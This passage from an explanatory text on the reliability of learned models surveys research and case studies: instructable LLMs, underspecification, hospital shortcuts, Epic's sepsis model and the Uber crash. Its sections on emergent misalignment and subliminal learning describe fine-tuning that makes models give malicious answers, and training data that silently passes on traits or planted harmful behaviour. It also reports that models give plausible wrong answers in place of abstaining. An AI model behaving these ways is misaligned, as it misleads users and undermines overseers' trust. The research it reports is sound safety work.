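None of these results shows that further training alone makes models more predictable, and *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that in important respects it had made them less so. The researchers tested 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. Some were raw models that could only continue a text. Developers had trained the others to follow instructions, using supervised examples and people's ratings. The researchers ranked the tasks by how difficult people expected them to be, asked each question in 15 wordings, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

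The larger and more instructable models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording, which agrees with Choi's results for small models. All the models did worse on tasks that people find harder, so human judgments of difficulty predicted success fairly well. But the improvement came mostly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, and errors on easy tasks persisted. A user who saw a model add two 50-digit numbers correctly might reasonably trust it with small sums, but it could sometimes get those wrong. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough for a user to stop checking the answers, except on a few science questions.

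The trained models also avoided answering less often. They gave plausible wrong answers where the raw models had often produced something that was clearly not an answer, and they were not much more likely to abstain on harder tasks. People asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused some of this by penalising answers that sounded hesitant, so the behaviour may reflect what the models learned to do more than any limit on training. They propose a loss that accounts for how difficult people expect a task to be and which errors people fail to spot. A letter classifier that learns to choose one of nine categories has the same problem on a smaller scale, because ordinary training never rewards it for passing a letter to a clerk.

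Later studies of newer models have more mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on 160 questions about the best explanation for something. Similar questions were difficult for both, with a correlation of 0.67. People were right 84.6% of the time on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% of the time on questions that at least three quarters got wrong. A person's own sense of difficulty would therefore have been a useful guide to where these models might fail.

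Human difficulty matches model difficulty less closely in word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time in puzzles where people found them easily. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-4o solved 78.1% of the items on which all three human judgments were correct and 31.8% of those on which all three were wrong. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the items on which all three were wrong. Its abilities were harder to infer from human difficulty because it did better than people would expect. A surprising success is less dangerous than a surprising failure, but it may lead staff to trust the model on easy cases that it gets wrong.

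Errors that look strange to people may still follow a pattern. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examined mistakes on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. A short program could reproduce a large fraction of the mistakes made by two reasoning models, so those mistakes came from systematically applying a wrong rule. If a classifier's errors are also systematic, readable rules might catch some of them.

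### Training models to predict themselves

A model that could accurately describe its own tendencies would save its users much of this work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve language models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Predictions based only on a description of the situation had a correlation of just 0.04 with the models' measured behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28. The models seemed to know how AI assistants usually behave but little about how they themselves differed, and they described themselves more favourably than they described the generic agent.

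Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. All four became much better at predicting themselves on the narrow task used in training, which measured how much a model tends to agree with what it is told. One version of Meta's Llama improved from a correlation of 0.46 to 0.93. The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, most of all in Llama, so part of what the model learned was about its behaviour before the training.

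After fine-tuning, the models described themselves more accurately on a test of discrimination in decisions about people. Some of this apparent self-knowledge arose because most of the models had also become more like other models, and so easier to predict without asking them anything. This change accounted for more than half of Llama's gain, smaller shares of the gains of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and none of DeepSeek's. The improvements didn't carry over consistently to other tests. A second kind of training raised Llama's success at predicting features of its next response from 45.8% to 73.6%, but hardly changed how well it described its general tendencies.

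Becoming more typical makes a model more predictable, because users can apply what they know about similar models. But it also makes agreement between models weaker evidence that they are right.

Training on a different kind of self-prediction has given better results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers edited prompts, recorded how each edit changed a model's behaviour, and trained models to predict these effects. Their predictions improved substantially, and the improvement carried over to a separate test with a hint planted in the prompt. This would be of little use to the claims office, which can already edit a letter and rerun the classifier.

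## Experiments on the risks that supervised training leaves

Supervised training corrects a model only on examples that people have labelled. If the claims office has no letters yet about a benefit that starts next year, nothing in the training determines how its classifier will sort those letters when they arrive. Because of the Rashomon effect, models that sort familiar letters equally well may treat unusual ones quite differently, and the ordinary test contains too few unusual letters to reveal the difference.

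### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Engineers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate

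β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. An outbreak with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. If nothing slows them, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first outbreak and under 5% at the peak of the second. Early case counts fit both equally well, so the forecast depends on arbitrary choices, such as the value of D from which the program starts its search. This model consists of three short equations, and being able to read them doesn't help.

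D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training many copies of each network, varying only random choices such as the starting weights. The table shows the copies' average accuracy on photographs and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | 50 copies of a standard network | 30 copies of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
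| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the scores of the standard network's copies varied about twenty times as much, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its score on pixelated ones. The larger network had learned from far more images and was more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores still varied.

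In the same study, ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from familiar types of camera but varied more on a type that was absent from training. Two of the copies were about equally well calibrated on the four familiar types but clearly differed in calibration on the new one. An office that changed scanners would therefore have to recheck its classifier's calibration.

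Differences of this kind can also affect fairness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a Google language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The versions' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do, with correlations to actual employment figures ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy was almost unrelated to this reliance, so a developer could have chosen a version that relied less on stereotypes with little or no loss of accuracy.

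The same thing happened with linear models that predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so a model can use any one of them. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that used different variants, and all did about equally well on British participants. Their accuracy varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and its correlation with their accuracy on the British group was only 0.135. Anyone could read the models' weights, but they don't show which variants affect eye pressure.

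Semenova and colleagues see an advantage in having a large set of good models, because some of them may be simple. To benefit from this variety, an organisation has to test for the behaviour it wants. The claims office could train ten classifiers from different random starts, test each on handwritten letters and on letters from people writing in a second language, and keep the one that does best. But in one set of language experiments, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, so a classifier chosen for handwriting may be no better at anything else. The results apply only to the classifier tested, so the office has to repeat the tests if it retrains the classifier next year on newer letters, even with the same procedure.

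### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

In an underspecified problem, chance determines which clues a model uses. Sometimes the training data favour a misleading clue, called a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

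A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which was not in the training data. It also scored lower on each training hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score was higher because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. In roughly 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares, knowing the hospital was therefore enough to get the order right. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

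A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates had caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets of equal size. When pneumonia was equally common in both hospitals, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as on its own hospitals' images. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one of them, the network's score rose on its own hospitals' images but not in Indiana. This is good evidence about the cause, though the size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

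A transparent model can take the same shortcut, as the rule that ranked images by hospital shows, since it is about as transparent as a model can be. But an image, unlike the heart study's table, has no columns for an analyst to check, and the clue may be spread over thousands of pixels.

Newer models still have this weakness. Pathology foundation models are networks that developers train on millions of tissue images and then adapt to tasks such as finding tumours. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 of them on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that technical differences between centres affected them all. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports that the models' internal features could be used to identify the source hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently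 labelled malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy samples. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found a similar pattern in ten models, which misidentified cancer types because they confused them with other tissue from the same hospital.

A model can contain information about the hospital without using it. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this information affects diagnoses by varying the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, from no link to each diagnosis coming from only one of two hospitals. The test data had no link, so any loss of accuracy as the training link grew stronger indicated reliance on the hospital. Accuracy fell in most cases. Averaged over four datasets and all strengths of the link, the best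 combination of models scored 85.0% and the worst 65.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that estimates the average differences between hospitals and removes them. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. This is probably because, when one hospital supplies most of the cancers, some of the difference between hospitals is the difference between cancer and healthy tissue, so the correction removes some of that too.

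More varied training data have worked better. In Kömen and colleagues' study, larger models trained on more diverse images did better, as did models that also learned from written reports. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that preliminary training on unlabelled images from several hospitals raised AUROC at a new hospital by about 0.095. Training a network to hide which hospital an image came from helped only sometimes.

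The claims office could create a shortcut by merging the post of two branches. Suppose one branch handles mostly appeals and its scanner leaves a grey border. The classifier might learn to use the border and do very well on the ordinary test, then miss appeals when the branch replaces its scanner. Testing the classifier on post from a third branch would probably reveal the problem, as would training it on equal shares of appeals from both branches and comparing the results.

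### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad output starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Unlike the faults in the medical models, which arose from ordinary data, it has appeared mostly in experiments where researchers deliberately used harmful training data, although many of the models were commercial.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and notes that the effect also occurred in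 an open model from Alibaba.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another model on the same insecure code but presented the code as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

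Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the standard version, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

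To find the cause, Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal signals into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. The feature with the strongest influence was one they call the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's signals caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the damaged models' signals suppressed them. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had already learned to represent such characters from its original training text, and that the bad advice made this representation more active. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that explanation but argues that it is incomplete, because the fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters.

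The persona explanation has led to some effective remedies. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a few persona-related directions from the model's internal signals throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an office that fine-tunes a supplier's model online usually lacks. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method to repair a model damaged by training on insecure code. They trained it further on 200 harmless examples, which removed the misalignment. But someone has to notice the damage before repairing it, and a test of only the model's intended task would not reveal it.

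How likely this is to happen by accident depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found that human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on web documents about villains and domination. These documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but questions and answers that a model generated from them did.

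Suppose the claims office wants a language model to draft replies to claimants. These results suggest a fairly low risk if the office fine-tunes the model on clerks' old replies, a few of which contain mistakes. The risk would be higher if it used thousands of unchecked practice replies that another model had written with plausible errors. The letter classifier can go wrong in fewer ways, because it can only choose a label from its fixed list. A transparent model such as a short rule list has no general behaviour that training could disturb.

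### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Organisations often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, because a small student is cheaper to run. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that never mention them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated part of the work on smaller open models, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud's team used for its main experiments.

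Researchers instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter kept only correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a student, which began as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the teacher's outputs. A control student learned from numbers generated without any instruction about animals. When asked for its favourite animal, the student in many cases named the teacher's favourite more often than the control did.

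Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly. In one case, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the results varied widely. Students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Google's Gemma3-4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost none. Van der Weijden and colleagues don't know why.

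Inspecting the data would not have helped much. A simple statistical model used to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's scored 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Restricting the teacher to shorter outputs didn't help either, because single digits transmitted the preferences more strongly than three-digit numbers. The claims office therefore can't assume that a student is safe just because it learned only from a teacher's category labels, although this study didn't test such labels.

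The effect also fails under some conditions, and researchers disagree about which ones. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary because the student needs internal structures similar to the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training text, size and design, and concludes that none of these has to match. A few clear cases of transfer between different models would refute the claim that a shared starting point is necessary, but they wouldn't show that such transfer is common or strong. Choosing a teacher from another model family may therefore reduce the risk without removing it.

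*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait disappears when the student's general instructions differ between training and testing. The effect is therefore fragile, but a test that uses different instructions from those used in training could miss it. The paper also notes that existing methods for preventing transfer require the developer to know which trait to look for. Someone with access to the training data can also plant harmful behaviour, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that such behaviour can pass from teacher to student.

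These experiments use contrived teachers and test for preferences, such as a fondness for pandas, that would do no harm in a benefits office. They also leave open what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student who keeps naming owls may like owls or may only tend to mention them. A transparent student would copy any mistakes in the teacher's labels, but it could hardly acquire an unrelated preference, because it has nowhere to represent one.

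### Forecasting side effects from the training data

If developers could tell from a dataset that it would damage a model, they could change the data before training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tested how well such damage can be predicted. Their forecasts use only the data and the model before fine-tuning, whereas Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts of worst-case failures require a trained model to test.

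The benchmark's more than 5,000 questions combine 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattering the user. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given failure. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them with 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, each with one harmful option. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless training caused in the same model.

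In the forecasting method that did best, a language model reads samples of the dataset and rates how strongly they push towards the failure in question and towards bad behaviour in general. A logistic regression then combines these ratings with how often that failure occurred in earlier experiments and how often the model being trained already chose harmful options. The regression is readable, but the ratings come from an opaque model. Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster only to weaker models, then tested it on datasets it had not seen and on the five most capable models.

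| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model ratings combined by logistic regression | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 |
| Open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| Best leading language model without special training (Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| Each model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The leading language models did little better than chance when given only the dataset and a description of the task. The low score for self-forecasts is consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models have little information about how they differ from other models, though the models being tested were also weaker than the other forecasters.

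An AUROC of 0.801 is useful for deciding which datasets to examine first, but it is too low for automatic approval. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the test so that half of the cases were harmful, the forecaster got 69.7% right. In the original test, about 22% of cases were harmful. If the forecaster is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, out of 100 cases with the original mix it would flag about 15 of the 22 harmful ones and 24 of the 78 harmless ones. Its probabilities are more informative than simple warnings. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for giving every case a 22% chance of harm.

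The forecaster relies almost entirely on the rating for general bad behaviour, so it is better at identifying datasets likely to do broad damage than at predicting the particular damage. This fits the persona explanation, but such a forecaster might miss data that cause only one specific failure.

Chen and colleagues also used the ratings to choose which examples to remove from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually gained fewer harmful tendencies on the multiple-choice test. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the score for harmful behaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, a difference too small to be conclusive. The models may behave differently in conversation than on multiple-choice questions, which would limit how well the forecasts predict behaviour in real use.

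Each dataset contained about 1,000 examples, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. The claims office has only one set of letters, and training and testing a classifier on them takes little more work than forecasting the result. Forecasting would be more useful to a company that has to choose among hundreds of datasets, or to one whose fine-tuned model could do harm before anyone finished testing it.

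## Evidence from systems in use and from failure investigations

Experiments usually isolate one part of a system, but in practice a learned component also depends on the staff who see its output, the records used to train it and the rules applied to its answers. Case histories show how these parts work together. They often trace harm to bad labels or bad rules, which could have done as much damage with a readable model.

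### One reader or two for a mammogram

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested a simple rule for saving some of their time. A learned model scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. If the software produced no score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

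The model was Transpara, a commercial deep-learning system whose code is secret. For scores of 8 and above, it also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after first looking at the image themselves, and they always decided whom to recall for further tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The number of interval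 cancers in the table comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| Result | With the model | Two readers, no model |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
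| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the model, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate alone doesn't prove a benefit. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test because they tend to be aggressive. Their rate was 12% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the model prevents them. The result is enough to show that reducing the readings did not raise the rate by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

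There were few failures in this trial, and the surrounding rules handled them. The software could not analyse 342 examinations, so two radiologists read them under the fallback procedure. The model also raised many doubtful alarms. It placed 655 examinations in its highest-risk group, and under the protocol radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of this group. Recalling the whole group would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 who were recalled.

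MASAI comes close to the kind of evidence London's argument requires, because it measured what happened to women under each arrangement. But the trial tested the score and the marks on the images together, so it can't separate their effects. It also had no transparent model for comparison, although one that works from raw images would be hard to build. All the mammograms came from one make of machine, in a programme that recalls few women by international standards.

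The result also comes from only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version looks at least as good, but a hospital that installs it relies partly on this retrospective comparison, not on the trial alone.

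### A learned judgment inside a chess program

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, could make the comparison that MASAI lacked, because they could put a handwritten component and a learned one in the same place in the program. The rest of the program is a readable search. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, assigns a value to the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies. It saves time by dropping moves that can't be the best. Suppose one move leaves White half a pawn ahead. If Black can answer a second move in a way that leaves White only a fifth of a pawn ahead, the program doesn't need to examine Black's other answers to the second move.

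Until 2020, the chess program Stockfish calculated the value of a position with a formula that experts had written and tuned using chess concepts. In August of that year, the developers added a small neural network that could calculate the value instead, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced. They had trained it to reproduce the values that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the program can update the value quickly on an ordinary processor.

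The developers then played the two versions against each other. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 points on the Elo chess rating scale. In 40,000 games with more computing power and time, the lead was about 89 points. A player with a 90-point lead can expect to score about 63%, counting a draw as half a win. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives a larger figure, but it compares two whole releases that also differed in other ways.

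For almost three years the developers kept the handwritten formula alongside the network. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons for deleting it. They thought it was probably the best formula of its kind, but by then the program used it only for positions in which one side was far ahead, where speed mattered more than accuracy. It made up about a quarter of the code, and nobody had found a way to use it to improve the network. In three matches of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by only about 2 Elo points. The developers had deleted it by 13 July 2023, the date of a follow-up cleanup recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023). *SF wiki exploration* quotes the project's estimate that the formula was about 250 points weaker than the network.

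Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, included a second, faster network for positions that were easy to judge. The developers removed this network in Stockfish 19 because it led to poor play in some positions. They didn't need to know why it misjudged those positions, because they could measure whether the program played better without it.

An opaque evaluation function carries little risk in chess. The search considers only legal moves, so the worst result of a bad evaluation is a lost game, and the developers can play 100,000 games before they accept a change. In terms of the break-even test, monitoring takes little effort and a large failure does almost no harm. The claims office can't compare classifiers this way, because it would misfile thousands of real appeals in the process.

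### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients who get early treatment are more likely to survive. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis. The software then applies a simple rule, alerting the medical team when a patient's score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

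The learned component in Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, a type of model that people can often read, but it was proprietary, so any opacity came mainly from secrecy. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used a definition of sepsis close to that of US health agencies and ignored any score that came after a clinician had started to act.

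On this test the Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, with alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. It identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed. When it raised an alert, the patient had sepsis 12% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

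The same account traces the gap to the training labels. Epic had treated a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to recognise sepsis that clinicians have already recognised, so it can score well on its own test and still give them little new information.

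The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, which revealed part of the outcome it was meant to predict, much like the leaked columns in the heart study. Publishing the coefficients might have exposed this leak, but it would not have shown how Epic had defined its labels.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses boosted trees and is harder to interpret than a regression. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

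| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for each encounter | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged encounters that became sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The less interpretable model performed better at every site. Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis, addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and let each hospital tune the model on its own patients, so the improvement cannot be credited to the trees alone. A regression with the same changes might have performed nearly as well.

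The second version still needs a lot of human work. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin in the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers had to leave out 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the table does not include them. The researchers also did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive.

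Such gaps between a supplier's figures and outside tests also occur beyond sepsis prediction. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally scored lower and more variably in real hospitals than in the company's own reports. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model.

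### The Uber test vehicle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the vehicle's records and published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The vehicle's perception software detected objects and labelled each one, and fixed rules used the label to predict where the object would go. For a bicycle or a car, the rules also used its earlier positions. They treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the rules stopped using its positions from before the change. Another rule delayed emergency action by one second after the software recognised a danger, because false alarms had been making the vehicle brake needlessly.

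The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was about 110 metres away. The software then changed its label for her several times, between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian, and the designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each change erased the record of her movement towards the vehicle's lane. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second delay used up most of that time, and the vehicle had barely begun to slow when it hit her.

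Two simulations tested changes to the system, but the board did not compare the perception software with a transparent model. Volvo, which had built the car, estimated that its emergency braking system would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations. Uber had disabled that system whenever its own computer was driving. Uber also reran the events with revised software that kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer imposed the delay. In that simulation, the vehicle started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Since Uber had also revised the perception software, the result can't be credited to the changes to the rules alone.

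A simple calculation suggests how much time the rules wasted. At about 19.5 metres per second, a vehicle that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in

19.5² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres,

ignoring the moment the brakes take to reach full force. The vehicle covered that distance in 1.4 seconds. It had tracked Herzberg for four times as long.

The learned component failed because its labels were unstable, but the rules made that weakness fatal. Uber could have written the rules to slow the car when an object's label kept changing. The rules were readable, yet nobody worked out what they would do in that case. The human operator, who was the fallback, was watching a programme on her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

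### Dutch childcare benefit and Amsterdam's Smart Check

From 2013, the Dutch Tax Administration used a model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check by hand. It had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect past claims. A high score sent the claim to an official but did not by itself stop a payment. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that these officials received no information about why a claim had scored highly.

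Official investigators checked whether the system complied with the law but did not compare it with a readable alternative. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used an applicant's nationality, recorded as Dutch or not Dutch, as an indicator of risk. The authority called this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality.

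Much of the harm came from the rules. For years, the Tax Administration held that parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid her own €200 share might have to repay the full €10,000. In its report *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, parliament, the administrative courts and the Tax Administration, which often failed to tell parents what proof was missing. Many families had come under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies and everyone who used them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

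Opacity made the discrimination harder to discover, but most of that opacity was secrecy. Anyone who saw the list of inputs could have objected to the use of nationality without understanding the model. A transparent model with the same input would also have discriminated, and even a fair model would have exposed families to a rule that took back everything for a small mistake.

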